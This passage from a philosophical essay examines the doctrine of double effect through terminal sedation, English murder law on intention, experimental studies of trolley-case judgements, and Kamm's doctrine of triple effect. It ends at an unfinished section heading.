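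The majority did not claim that intentions would differ in every case. It replied to Stevens that, "in the absence of omniscience", the state could act on a reasonable distinction. To survive the plaintiffs' challenge, New York's distinction needed only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, such as protecting vulnerable patients from pressure to die. The decision therefore gives little support to the moral claim that Moss acts wrongly and Reed does not. It allowed states to ban assisted suicide but did not require them to, and New York has since legalised it. *Medical Aid in Dying Act takes effect Wednesday in NYS* (Brodsky, 2026) counts New York as the thirteenth state to do so, from 5 August 2026. CBS News lists conditions including a prognosis of six months or less confirmed by two doctors, a mental health evaluation and a five-day wait. Patients must administer the drug themselves.

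### Terminal sedation

The *Vacco* plaintiffs made another comparison, which poses a greater problem for the doctrine than ordinary pain relief does. When no painkiller works, doctors may sedate a dying patient until she is unconscious and keep her so. The plaintiffs used the term "terminal sedation" for the practice in which doctors also withhold food and water. If the disease does not kill her first, dehydration will. The majority replied to this comparison in its footnote about double effect.

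Six months after the decision, Quill, Dresser and Brock (1997) argued in *The rule of double effect* that the reply fails. They contrasted high doses of opioids, which carry a risk of death that nobody wants, with terminal sedation, which inevitably causes death, often as the patient wishes. Its overall goal is to relieve suffering, but doctors withdraw life-prolonging treatment "with the intent of hastening death". Applied consistently, the doctrine would forbid a practice that law and medical ethics usually accept.

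Inevitability alone does not prove their point, since a tactical bomber may also be certain that civilians will die. Their point depends on the role of the death in the plan. A deeply unconscious patient is no longer suffering, as far as anyone can tell, and she would be no less comfortable if she lived for another month. Unconsciousness relieves her suffering, so her death isn't needed to relieve it.

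The withheld fluids are harder to explain. A doctor might withhold them because the patient refused them in advance, or because a drip would do her no good, and need not aim at her death in either case. But if doctor and patient agree to stop fluids so that she will die sooner, they intend her death, which is wrong under the doctrine. Quill and colleagues are right about those cases, and there may be many, but they have not shown that every terminal sedation is one of them.

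McIntyre thinks the majority combined two separate justifications. The majority says that a doctor whose drugs hasten death does not intend the death, and that the disease causes the death when she withholds food and water. Sedation followed by dehydration fits neither description well, because the sedation makes the patient dependent on care that the doctor then withholds. McIntyre concludes that double effect straightforwardly justifies deep sedation only if the doctor also provides life-sustaining treatment.

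A stricter reading would question even that. Giebel (2016), in *End-of-Life Options and Double Effect*, says supporters of terminal sedation must prove that neither coma nor death is the end or the means. They cannot prove this of the coma, because sedation relieves suffering by making the patient unconscious. They would do better to argue that unconsciousness, like an amputation, is a loss a doctor may deliberately impose for the patient's benefit. This is reasonable, but Moss could then say the same about death.

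The doctrine remains very popular in this area, and Faris et al. (2021) suggest that its strong link with palliative sedation reflects the medical community's discomfort with complex end-of-life decisions. McIntyre proposes that doctors be allowed to hasten death deliberately in extreme cases, where the patient asks for it and nothing short of sedation relieves her suffering. A traditional defender of the doctrine would reject this proposal, but it does at least make people argue about which kinds of suffering are bad enough to justify this, a question they can avoid while they argue about what the doctor intended.

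### Intention in English murder law

English courts may treat a result as intended even if the person did not aim at it. In the leading case, *R v. Woollin* (House of Lords, 1998), a man lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the child's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that Woollin had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the boy. But under English law an intention to cause really serious injury is enough for murder, so the jury had to decide whether he had intended such injury.

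The trial judge told the jurors that they could find such an intention if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords held that this test was too wide because it blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and they replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Where a defendant may not have desired the result, a jury may find that he intended it only if death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and he realised this.

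Lord Steyn accepted that the rule would sometimes exclude a murder conviction where people might expect one. For example, a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. The tactical bomber, however, is sure that the children beside the factory will die, so a jury could find that he intended their deaths in this legal sense, even if he did not intend them on Bratman's account.

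Criminal law has a reason to define intention so broadly. Suppose someone blows up an airliner in flight to collect insurance on its cargo. He does not aim at the passengers' deaths, but nobody wants to acquit him of murder on that ground. A defender of double effect can condemn him under the proportionality condition, as with Foot's oil merchants. A jury that must decide only whether he intended to kill cannot apply that condition, so under a narrow definition of intention it would have to acquit him.

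The same breadth creates a problem for Reed if she is certain that her dose will kill. In 1957, at the murder trial of Dr John Bodkin Adams, the judge, Patrick Devlin, told the jury that a doctor aiding the dying need not calculate in minutes or hours how her medicines affect the length of a patient's life. *Woollin* came decades later, and lawyers disagree about how the two fit together. Teaching guidance from Oxford University Press offers two possibilities. *Woollin* leaves the finding of intention to the jury, so jurors could decline to find it in a caring doctor. Or there may be a special rule, suggested by commentary on the 1999 trial of Dr David Moor, that a doctor who does not aim at death cannot have that intention.

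Leaving the matter entirely to the jury means that a doctor cannot know before she acts whether she is committing murder, while a special rule for doctors would require the courts to explain why doctors' knowledge counts for less than other people's. According to a legal analysis published by the Gosport Independent Panel, which investigated deaths at an English hospital, the general principles of murder apply to doctors as to anyone else. The analysis also raises the question whether someone who acts for benevolent reasons, knowing that death is virtually certain, must count as intending it. Huxtable (2004), in *Get out of jail free?*, calls the law in this area unclear, incoherent and partial in its application. *Final exit* reports the further criticism that doctors can comply with requests for death and avoid prosecution by describing their aim as pain relief.

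It would be clearer to say that Reed intends the death in the legal sense but has a justification. English judges have reasoned in roughly this way about surgery. In 2000 the Court of Appeal considered whether surgeons could separate conjoined twins when the operation would save one and kill the other, Mary. According to Casemine's summary, the court applied *Woollin* to the doctors' knowledge that Mary's death was virtually certain, but it still allowed the operation. Treating Reed's case similarly would focus attention on the patient's pain, her consent and the alternatives to the drug, and would give doctors less reason to misdescribe their state of mind.

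### Whether a doctor should examine her own intentions

Judith Jarvis Thomson also thought that moral philosophers should disregard the doctor's state of mind. In *Physician-Assisted Suicide: Two Moral Arguments* (1999), she considers a case in which the only doctor available has the wrong intention. Suppose Moss is alone on duty, and only the lethal dose will relieve his patient, who has asked for it. If his intention makes the injection impermissible, he must leave her in pain, although Reed would be permitted to give the same injection. A doctor who could not tell which result she was aiming at would also have to withhold it. Thomson found this absurd. In deciding what to do, a doctor should consider how bad the pain is, what the drug will do and what the patient wants, and she can't learn any of this by examining her motives.

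In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon explains why intentions seem to matter anyway. He distinguishes whether an act is permissible from how well the agent reasoned in choosing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, intending a harm does not make an otherwise permissible act impermissible, but it can show what was wrong with the agent's reasoning. Intentions also help us predict what people will do. A hospital that discovered Moss's plan would have good reason to supervise him, but only because of injections he might give later, such as a lethal dose to tomorrow's patient when a small one would do.

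Defenders of the doctrine can reply that people don't have to examine their own minds to apply it. People choose plans rather than mere movements of a syringe, and Moss can ask whether he may end his patient's suffering by killing her, just as he can ask whether he may use a particular drug. Under the doctrine, he must drop that plan and adopt Reed's. He can do this even if he still hopes the patient will die, because an intention is more than a hope. He gives only what the pain requires, checks on her and does not inject again if she survives. This is a good answer to Thomson's complaint that the doctrine would leave the patient in pain, because she still gets relief.

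It works less well if Moss refuses to change his plan. Suppose a nurse knows what he intends, and knows that he is about to give exactly the dose Reed would have given. Surely she should not stop him. A defender may consistently reply that she is right to let a wrongful act happen for the patient's sake. But if the wrong gives neither the nurse nor the patient any reason to prevent the act, it begins to look like a fault in Moss rather than in what he does.

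Ralph Wedgwood, in *Defending Double Effect* (2011), tries to explain why the act itself is wrong. He argues that an agent who intends a harm is more involved in bringing it about than one who only foresees it, and that this strengthens the reason against the act. This fits Bratman's observation about plans, because Moss has organised his efforts around the death and Reed has not. But the argument will persuade only those who already think that reasons against an act can depend on the agent's relation to the outcome. Thomson could ask why the patient should care how involved her doctor was, since she dies at the same hour either way.

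In *The Ends of Harm* (2011), Victor Tadros argues that intention can affect whether an act is permissible. He objects to harming people as a means because it makes them serve purposes that they have no duty to serve. Quinn similarly objects that the agent treats the victim as available for his use. Tadros's objection fits the terror bomber's killing of civilians well, but it fits poorly when a patient wants to die and her doctor kills her for her own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Quinn and Kamm among those who think that a doctor may deliberately hasten death in such circumstances. It adds that if an earlier death would be good for the patient, it is not a harm, so a secular version of double effect does not apply.

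Discrimination gives defenders a stronger example. The contrast between "because of" and "in spite of" in *Vacco* comes from a Supreme Court discrimination case about a hiring preference for veterans that mostly benefited men. An employer who rejects a candidate because of her race acts wrongly, even if he could permissibly have rejected her for lack of experience. It would be strange to say that he acts permissibly but for a bad reason, so the claim that intentions never affect permissibility is probably too strong. But the employer also denies the candidate fair consideration, which she had a right to, and it is not obvious that Moss denies his patient anything comparable.

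Moss's intention might make the injection wrong if the patient has not asked to die. Suppose she accepted the risk of an earlier death only because she wanted relief, and was hoping for one more visit from her family. Moss is then trying to bring about a death she wants to delay, and she would presumably refuse the injection if she knew why he was giving it. She agreed to treatment by a doctor who was trying to make her comfortable, not to a plan to end her life. Intention would then affect whether Moss may act because it affects whether she has consented, and no general rule about means and side effects would be needed to explain this.

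## Switch and Footbridge: whether ordinary judgement follows the doctrine

People who think carefully about the case of the two doctors disagree about it. Switch and Footbridge are more useful to defenders of double effect because most people agree that the bystander may divert the trolley in Switch but may not push the man in Footbridge. Each act kills one person and saves five, so the number of deaths cannot explain the difference in judgement, but the distinction between means and side effects might.

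Defenders who argue this way make the psychological claim that ordinary people judge harms in line with the means principle, and the moral claim that this is some evidence that the principle is true. Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, observe that philosophers have commonly rested the doctrine on its ability to explain firm intuitions, and that this argument is weaker if ordinary moral thinking ignores the distinction. Experiments can directly test only the psychological claim, but they can also make the moral claim more or less believable if they show where people's judgements come from.

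### Three readings of the verdicts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides writers on the trolley cases into three groups. John Mikhail, a legal scholar, belongs to the group that takes the two verdicts as proof that a principle about means and side effects unconsciously guides moral judgement. Drawing on linguistics, he compares this to the way English speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical even if they cannot state the rule it breaks. He thinks people also have a tacit moral grammar, perhaps innate and universal, that they use to divide an action into goals, means and side effects before they judge it.

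Mikhail's statement of double effect, which Feltz and May quote, has conditions much like Mangan's, but its ban on direct intention applies to otherwise prohibited acts, such as battery or homicide. Battery is, roughly, harmful contact that the victim has not agreed to. Including battery avoids part of the closeness problem, because the bystander in Footbridge plainly intends the trolley to hit the man, even if he could claim that he does not need the man to die.

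Thomson later changed her mind about the bystander case. In articles of 1976 and 1985 she accepted that a bystander may divert the trolley. In 2008 she argued that he may not, and suggested that people think otherwise because they have not reflected enough. In her argument, the bystander has a third option of turning the trolley onto himself, though he has no duty to do so. Thomson thinks that if he would not give up his own life for the five, he may not decide that a stranger must die for them.

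Foot's explanation of her examples seems to lead to the same conclusion. The driver of her tram will kill either five people or one, so a strict duty not to injure people gives him a reason to steer towards the one. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody, so the same duty gives him a reason to leave the switch alone. Elizabeth Anscombe, who held an absolute version of double effect, also denied that the doctrine permits anyone to divert the trolley. If these philosophers are right, the popular judgement about Switch is mistaken, and a principle that accounts for it shows only why people make that mistake.

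McIntyre takes no position on whether the bystander may divert the trolley. She denies that double effect could explain why he may, since the deaths that Foot's oil merchants wrongly caused were side effects too. If the bystander may divert the trolley, McIntyre thinks some other consideration must justify the death in Switch. Double effect would explain, at most, why people object to Footbridge.

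Of these views, only Mikhail's depends on how ordinary people judge new cases. He could be right about the psychology even if Thomson were right that people judge Switch wrongly.

### A survey on the web

Between September 2003 and January 2004, about five thousand people judged trolley cases on a Harvard website called the Moral Sense Test. Each read four short stories in random order and said whether the act in each was morally permissible. One story was a control, in which the agent could save everyone without harming anyone, and the researchers excluded the few people who got it wrong. To prevent one story from affecting the answer to another, they compared only each person's answer to the first story they saw.

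Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, reported that 89% of participants thought a passenger could permissibly turn a runaway train onto a side track, as in Switch, but only 11% thought a man could permissibly shove a large man off a footbridge. Feltz and May give 85% and 12% as typical figures. The difference appeared in every group large enough to test, whether the researchers divided people by nationality, religion, education, age or sex.

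A gap of 78 percentage points is very large for an experiment of this kind, but it is weak evidence for the means principle because the stories differ in several ways. Frank touches his victim and exposes him to a new danger, whereas Denise redirects an existing danger without touching anyone. The researchers therefore wrote another pair of stories without these differences.

In Loop, Ned can divert the train onto a side track that leads back to the five. A heavy man stands on the side track, and the five would survive only because the train hit him and slowed down. In Man-in-Front, Oscar can throw the same switch, but a heavy object behind the man would slow the train even if he were not there. The man's death is therefore part of Ned's means and a side effect for Oscar. Neither touches anyone, and both redirect an existing danger.

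Of the people who read these stories first, 56% said that Ned may throw the switch and 72% said that Oscar may. Hauser and colleagues concluded that people use the principle of double effect. The result supports the means principle if the stories differ in no other way, but the gap has shrunk from 78 points to 16. The wording is also flawed, because the Loop story, unlike the Man-in-Front story, calls the man himself a "heavy object", which may have made Ned's act sound more callous. Some later experiments found no difference between the two cases.

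Even if the 16-point difference is real, more than half of these people accepted a killing as a means. The absolute version of double effect therefore does not describe what most of them thought. The weaker version is consistent with the result, because it implies only that Ned's act is harder to justify than Oscar's.

Only 5.8% of people who judged both cases in a single session gave them different verdicts. Hauser and colleagues put this down to the stories' similar wording, which may have led people to repeat their first answer. They went back to people who had judged only one story and had answered as the doctrine predicts, by either condemning Ned or approving of Oscar. Of these, 207 judged the other story, on average about twenty weeks after the first test. A third gave the answers that double effect predicts for both cases, and the rest treated Ned and Oscar alike, although the researchers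 had picked a group that was likely to distinguish them.

Education may also matter. Among people who had studied some moral philosophy, 53% approved of Ned and 78% of Oscar, a gap nearly twice as wide as among everyone else. But among people who had judged both stories, those who had studied some moral philosophy were not significantly more likely to judge them differently.

### Judging without being able to say why

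If people apply the means principle deliberately, those who judge the two cases differently should be able to explain why. Hauser and colleagues asked them for explanations, and counted one as sufficient if it named any real difference between the two stories, even one unrelated to double effect. After excluding blank answers and answers that added facts to the story, the researchers had 330 explanations of why Denise may act and Frank may not, of which only 30% were sufficient. Among people who had read some moral philosophy, the figure was 41%. For Ned and Oscar, there were only 23 usable explanations, and three were sufficient. Many people said that they had a gut feeling, or that killing is wrong, which does not explain why they approved of one killing and not the other.

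Cushman, Young and Hauser ran a larger test in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006). They compared the means principle, which they called the intention principle, with two others. The action principle is that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and the contact principle is that causing harm by touching the victim is worse than causing it without touching them.

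They wrote eighteen pairs of stories, six for each principle, and tried to make the stories in each pair differ in only one respect. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man from a footbridge, so that a runaway boxcar will hit him and slow down before it reaches five others. To test the means principle, they paired this story with one in which Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track, and the same movement happens to drop a man in front of it. To test the contact principle, they paired Evan's story with one in which a man pushes the victim himself. To test the action principle, they paired it with one in which a man declines to pull a lever that would stop the victim from falling.

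The 332 participants rated each act from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). Afterwards the researchers showed them some of the pairs on which their judgements had matched what one of the principles predicts, and asked them to explain those judgements. The table gives the difference between the ratings in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the answers vary. By convention, 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

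| Principle | Difference between paired ratings, smallest to largest | Explanations that could account for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Causing harm is worse than allowing it | 0.13 to 0.84 | 81% |
| Harm by touch is worse than harm without it | 0.07 to 0.62 | 60% |
| Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect | 0.15 to 0.70 | 32% |

The ratings followed the means principle in all six of its pairs, which is better evidence than a single comparison between Ned and Oscar. But the difference was below 0.3 in five of the pairs and 0.70 in the sixth, so an average over the six would make the effect look larger than it usually was.

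The explanations differed far more than the ratings did. When Cushman and colleagues asked about means and side effects, participants were unsure how to justify the judgement in 22% of the answers, and in 17% they denied any moral difference between the cases. People asked about contact could usually identify it, but some then rejected it as a justification. One wrote that the view that had guided their answers "is hard to justify now".

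These results fit Mikhail's analogy with grammar well. People followed a pattern they could not describe, and the researchers concluded that the means principle works mostly as intuition. The analogy does not support the moral claim in the same way, because what native speakers find acceptable largely determines what is grammatical in their language, whereas a whole population can be wrong about what is permissible. People who cannot say what they are responding to also cannot say why it should matter, so defenders of the doctrine must supply the reason. Quinn's point about treating victims as available for one's purposes is one such reason, but the experiments do not show that it is the reason people have.

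### What pushing adds

People object to Footbridge far more strongly than to Loop, although both agents use a man's body to stop a trolley. In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) looked for the cause of this difference and suspected personal force, their term for force on the victim that comes from the agent's own muscles. Pushing someone with a pole involves personal force without touch. Shooting someone involves neither, because the explosion in the gun drives the bullet.

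People recruited in public places in New York and Boston each judged one of four versions of Footbridge. A man called Joe pushed the victim with his hands, pushed him with a pole, or dropped him through a trapdoor using a switch that was either beside the victim or some distance away. Neither Joe's distance from the victim nor touching him made a detectable difference to people's ratings. But they rated using the nearby switch 0.4 of a standard deviation more acceptable than using the pole. The victim's body stops the trolley in every version, so the means principle cannot account for this difference.

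The researchers found the same pattern with a speedboat that must lose a passenger to reach five drowning swimmers in time. On the seven-point scale, pushing the passenger overboard scored 2.28 by hand and 2.33 with an oar, while accelerating so that he fell off the back scored 3.3.

Another experiment used Loop, Man-in-Front and two new cases to test whether personal force and harm as a means strengthen each other. In both new cases, a man is standing on a narrow footbridge between Joe and a switch that Joe must reach to save the five. In one, Joe runs for the switch and knocks the man off as he passes. In the other, Joe has to push him out of the way first. People rated the deliberate push as significantly less acceptable than the other three acts, which they rated about equally. Greene and colleagues inferred that intention matters only in combination with something else, such as personal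 force.

Greene and colleagues counted the push as a harm that Joe intends. On the counterfactual test, however, Joe does not intend the man's death, because he would push him even if he expected him to land unhurt. Joe also has no use for the man, and his plan would be easier if the man were not there. The experiment may therefore show how people react to a deliberate shove rather than to killing as a means. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, Joe's plan requires the push but not the harm, and add that the same could be said of the ordinary Footbridge case. The closeness problem makes it hard to test the doctrine of double effect in an experiment, as well as to state it.

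In their last and more informative analysis, they went back to the 2006 ratings and sorted the nineteen stories about actions by whether the harm was a means and whether the agent used personal force. These are the average ratings, where 4 means permissible.

| | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 | 1.61 |
| Without personal force | 3.58 | 4.25 | 0.67 |

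Personal force more than doubled the effect of harming as a means. Without personal force, harming as a means still made a statistically significant difference of 0.67. This counts against the stronger conclusion from the footbridge experiment, that intention has no influence by itself. The sizes of these differences are rough estimates, because the sample had only nineteen stories, and only three of them combined personal force with harm as a means.

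People may also not believe the stories. Greene and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that Joe's plan would work in real life as described. Those who expected a worse outcome tended to rate his act as less acceptable, even though the researchers had asked everyone to suspend disbelief. Some of the objection to pushing the man may therefore come from reasonable doubt that a human body would stop a trolley. The researchers warn that participants may also have lowered their estimates afterwards to fit a judgement they had already made.

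Greene and colleagues end by challenging philosophers who support double effect because it seems intuitively right. The intuition comes with a sensitivity to muscular force, which no one regards as morally important, and they ask whether defenders will accept this "shotgun marriage". A defender can answer that such force makes the reaction stronger without being its source, much as a crime committed in front of us upsets us more than one we read about. This is a fair answer, but someone who gives it can no longer cite the strength of the reaction to Footbridge as support for the doctrine. Only the small part of the reaction that remains when nobody pushes anyone can support it.

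### A hundred and one studies

Feltz and May tried to measure how small it is. They combined 101 studies with 24,058 participants in total. They included unpublished studies because researchers are less likely to publish an experiment that finds no effect. They used only studies of what participants thought someone should do, and left out those about blame or punishment. They tested for publication bias and found no sign of it.

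Overall, people judged harm as a means more severely than harm as a side effect, but the size of the difference depended heavily on whether the agent touched the victim. The table separates studies in which the agent touched the victim only in the means case, such as those comparing Footbridge with Switch, from studies without that difference, such as those comparing Loop with Man-in-Front. The first two rows are in standard deviations.

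| Kind of study | Contact in the means case only | No such difference in contact |
|---|---|---|
| The same people rated both cases | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Different people rated each case | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| People answered yes or no | odds ratio of about 7 | odds ratio of about 2.2 |

An odds ratio here compares the odds that people will permit a harm as a side effect with the odds that they will permit it as a means. If half of them permit it as a means, an odds ratio of 2.2 implies that about 69% will permit it as a side effect, and an odds ratio of 7 implies that about 88% will.

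The odds ratio of 7 is a correction. The authors' manuscript gives the logarithm of this ratio as 2.97 and converts it to an odds ratio of 19.48. But the 95% confidence interval it gives for the logarithm is 1.50 to 2.45, which excludes 2.97. The middle of that interval is about 1.97, and the reported test statistic implies the same number, so 2.97 is almost certainly a misprint that carried over into the conversion. The corrected odds ratio is still large, but it is only a little over a third of the printed one.

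Feltz and May describe contact as moderating the effect, which suggests that touching a victim makes people care more about whether he is used as a means. Their comparison cannot establish this, because in the studies with contact, the means case involves both touching the victim and using him as a means, while the side-effect case involves neither. The gap would be wider in these studies even if people objected to each feature independently. Testing whether the two features strengthen each other requires cases with both, with neither, and with each alone, as in the reanalysis of the nineteen stories.

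The column without contact is therefore the better estimate of the means principle alone. All three figures in it differ from zero, but not by much. When different people rated each case, for example, the 95% interval ran from 0.02 to 0.80, so the true average could be almost zero or quite large. Results also varied widely between studies, and in at least one study people judged harm as a side effect more harshly than harm as a means. Feltz and May conclude that the effect is small but real, and that the studies that did not find it probably had too few participants. That seems right on their evidence, but an effect that needs a large sample to detect is less obvious than defenders had claimed.

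### Forty-two countries

Most of these experiments used English speakers or people from a few rich countries. If the means principle belongs to a universal moral grammar, it should also appear elsewhere. The largest test used the Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars that also offered visitors three classic trolley cases, illustrated. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed the answers of 70,000 people in ten languages.

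On average across countries, 81% would sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. An earlier project, Many Labs 2, had smaller samples and found less consistent results. People significantly preferred acting in Switch to Loop in 11 of its 19 countries. In six others the difference was in the same direction but not significant, and in two it was slightly reversed.

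The difference between Switch and Loop bears most closely on double effect, since nobody uses personal force in either case. It was small and similar across the countries with large samples. The difference between Loop and Footbridge was about twice as large and varied a good deal between countries. Awad and colleagues think that the common order of the three cases reflects basic mental processes rather than local customs. That is plausible, but the order does not show which processes are involved. The website did not include Man-in-Front, so people may have disliked something else about Loop, such as the track leading back towards the five.

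Half of these people were willing to push the man, compared with 11% on the Harvard website. The question may explain part of the difference, since the Moral Machine asked what the man in the picture should do, while the Harvard site asked whether an act was permissible. The sample probably explains part of it too. Of the about 20,000 visitors who described themselves, three quarters were men, three quarters were under 32, and most had been to college. Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that younger generations find such sacrifices more acceptable. A defender can no longer assume that nearly everyone condemns the act in Footbridge. The claim that people object to it more than to Switch has held up much better than the claim that they think it forbidden.

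In all three cases, people were also less willing to sacrifice someone in countries where it is hard to replace old friends and partners with new ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that people there have more to lose by expressing an unpopular opinion, since other research has found that those who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy. If so, some answers reflect concern for reputation as well as moral judgement. But this concern affects Switch as much as Footbridge, so it does not explain why people rank the cases as they do.

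### What a small effect could mean

Feltz and May consider three conclusions one could draw from a small effect. The sceptical one is that the means principle has no independent place in ordinary moral thought. The psychologist Joshua Greene has argued that people have a kind of mental alarm that responds to typical acts of violence, which are active, close at hand and deliberately harmful. On this view, people would respond to harming as a means because it helps set off the alarm, not because they apply a principle.

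Feltz and May doubt this because some experiments have found the effect in cases without violence. In one kind of case, bleach is flowing towards five rare books. Many people accept diverting it so that it destroys one other book instead, but are less willing to use somebody's book as a barrier to turn the bleach aside. It is hard to see why an alarm for violence would respond to one choice and not the other, although there are too few such studies to be sure.

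The conclusion most favourable to double effect is that people care about the difference between means and side effects, and that contact helps them notice it. Feltz and May compare this to seeing a red object. You need your eyes open, but your open eyes are not your reason for thinking that the object is red. Similarly, a push might help people notice that someone is using the victim, and they would be objecting to that use. This would also explain why so few participants could state the principle.

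It is less able to explain the answers of people who judged both Loop and Man-in-Front. The stories differ only in whether the man stops the train, and reading both should draw attention to that difference, yet hardly anyone who read them in one session gave different answers. These people may have missed the difference anyway or wanted to seem consistent, but they may also have noticed it and thought it did not matter. Defenders of the doctrine have also not usually thought the distinction hard to notice, so they would have to revise that view.

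Several compromises lie between these. The means principle might matter only as part of a broader concern with violence, or with how deeply an agent is involved in a harm, which is close to Wedgwood's defence of the doctrine. Or perhaps only some people hold the principle. If half the population drew the distinction sharply, with a difference of one standard deviation, and the other half ignored it, the average difference would be half a standard deviation, which is close to what many studies find. The follow-up to the Harvard survey, where a third of a favourable group separated Ned from Oscar, is consistent with this. Double effect would then divide ordinary people much as it divides philosophers, and a defender could not appeal to common sense against those who reject it.

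The principle might also apply only to some kinds of harm. Feltz and May suggest that it could matter more for damage to property or the environment, where we generally let people take some risks, than for killing, where we are reluctant to let people cause a death either as a means or as a side effect. This would be odd, since the doctrine's defenders have applied it mainly to killing. But Feltz and May report experiments on euthanasia in which people gave similar answers whether the death was a means or a foreseen side effect. Their answers depended instead on whether the patient had asked to die. If those results hold up, most people who heard about Dr Moss would care less about why he gave the injection than about whether his patient wanted it.

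## The looping track and the doctrine of triple effect

Psychologists have used Loop to find out how much people care about the difference between means and side effects. Judith Jarvis Thomson originally devised the case to argue, in her 1985 article "The Trolley Problem", that the doctrine of double effect is false. Frances Kamm agrees that the bystander in Loop may divert the trolley, but thinks that the doctrine of triple effect can explain why.

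### Thomson's extra piece of track

In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only if it hits the man standing on that track. Thomson argues, as Liao explains, that a bystander who diverts the trolley seems to intend that it hit the man, because the collision is needed to save the five, as in Footbridge. Double effect would then forbid the diversion. But diverting the trolley seems as permissible in Loop as it does in Switch. The layouts differ only by a stretch of track beyond the man, which the trolley never reaches, and Thomson asks how that could matter morally. If it can't, double effect is wrong to forbid the diversion.

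Her original layout has a complication, as Otsuka (2008) points out in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*. If the five had been absent, the trolley would have gone round the loop the other way and killed the man from behind. Michael Costa argued that this partly explains why the bystander may divert the trolley, since the five have been shielding the man. Otsuka and Liao both remove the complication by stipulating that, without the five, the trolley would run on harmlessly down the main line.

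The argument is most damaging to the absolute version of double effect. On the weaker version, saving five lives might be enough to justify killing the man as a means. Liao makes a similar point about Quinn's principle, which does not rule out harmful direct agency. But the man in Footbridge is also killed as a means to saving five people. Anyone who thinks that five lives justify the killing in Loop therefore needs something besides double effect to explain why the bystander in Footbridge may not push him.

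A defender could instead deny that the bystander may divert the trolley in Loop. Norcross (2008) attributes this view to the philosopher Henry Richardson in *Off Her Trolley?*, and it would allow a simple prohibition on harming some people as a means of benefiting others. Richardson must then say that the extra track matters, but this is less strange than Thomson makes it sound. If the man jumped clear, the five would still live in Switch but would die in Loop. The track therefore changes what his death contributes to saving them, even though the trolley never runs over it. Loop refutes double effect only for someone who is surer that the bystander may divert the trolley than that harming as a means is harder to justify.

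### Acting because of an effect

Kamm is sure that the bystander may divert the trolley, but she denies that in doing so he must intend it to hit the man. Her argument in *Intricate Ethics* (2007) begins with the example of a party.

A host wants to throw a party so that she and her friends can have fun. She knows it will leave a big mess, and she would not hold it if she had to clean up alone. But she expects her friends to feel indebted to her and therefore help. Kamm says that the host throws the party *because* her friends will feel indebted, but not *in order to* make them feel indebted. Indebtedness is unpleasant, so the host relies on a small harm to her friends without aiming at it.

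Kamm thus adds a third category to intended and merely foreseen effects, namely effects that an agent does not intend but that help persuade her to act. Otsuka reports that Thomas Hurka suggested the name "triple effect" for the resulting doctrine.

Kamm's claim conflicts with a common assumption about rational planning, that someone who intends an end also intends to bring about whatever she believes she must to achieve it. Elizabeth Anscombe thought it nonsense to say that a person does not intend the means she takes to her end. Kamm answers with a case in which a man wants to open some wine and knows that he needs the corkscrew from the kitchen. A friend has left it on a tray of dessert that he is about to carry in. He need not intend to bring in the corkscrew, since it will arrive with the dessert anyway, and he might even refuse to make a special trip for it. This is convincing, but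 only because he has another good reason to carry in the tray. For Loop to work in the same way, the bystander must have a good reason to divert the trolley other than that it will hit the man.

Kamm also uses the party to object to the counterfactual test. The host would not throw the party if her friends would not feel indebted, so the test counts their indebtedness as something she intends, wrongly in Kamm's view. Kamm concludes that the test is unreliable and therefore cannot show that the bystander intends to hit the man, even though the bystander would leave the trolley alone if it were going to miss him. In the debate about the two bombers, the test seemed to have the opposite fault of counting too few harms as intended.

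In place of the test she uses Bratman's three marks of intention, and argues that the bystander need not show any of them.

- *Looking for means.* The bystander does not search for ways to hit the man. He notices that turning the trolley away from the five will also cause it to hit the man, without his doing anything extra.
- *Persistence.* In a variant called Extra Push, the diverted trolley would jump over the man and carry on towards the five, unless the bystander gave it another push. He does not need this push to turn the trolley away from the front. Kamm accepts that anyone who gave it would intend to hit the man, but says that a bystander who diverts the trolley in Loop need not be willing to give it.
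- *Ruling out conflicting plans.* The bystander could divert the trolley and then try to push the man out of its way. If he fails, the collision saves the five. If he succeeds, they are no worse off than before, and they have at least had a chance.

Kamm then distinguishes primary from secondary reasons for acting. A primary reason is the goal that makes the act worth considering. A secondary reason is the fact that something will take care of a defeater, a problem that would otherwise make the act not worthwhile. The agent needs both kinds of reason but, according to Kamm, aims only at what the primary reason describes. Kamm thinks the party and Loop have the same structure.

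| | The party | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reason | The host and her friends will have fun | The trolley will not hit the five from the front |
| Problem the act creates | There will be a mess | The trolley will approach the five from behind |
| Secondary reason | The friends will feel indebted and clean up | The trolley will hit the man and stop |

Kamm has reservations about the doctrine. Otsuka notes that she raises several problems for it in the same book and also looks for principles of permissible harm that do not mention the agent's state of mind. Norcross describes how her other account applies to Loop. Diverting the trolley frees the five from their first problem, and Kamm says that the trolley's being away from them constitutes this freedom rather than causing it. If we ignore what happens next, they are already safe. The man's death only keeps them safe, by stopping a new threat.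 Both of her accounts therefore rely on treating the trolley's approach from behind as a second threat.

### One threat or two

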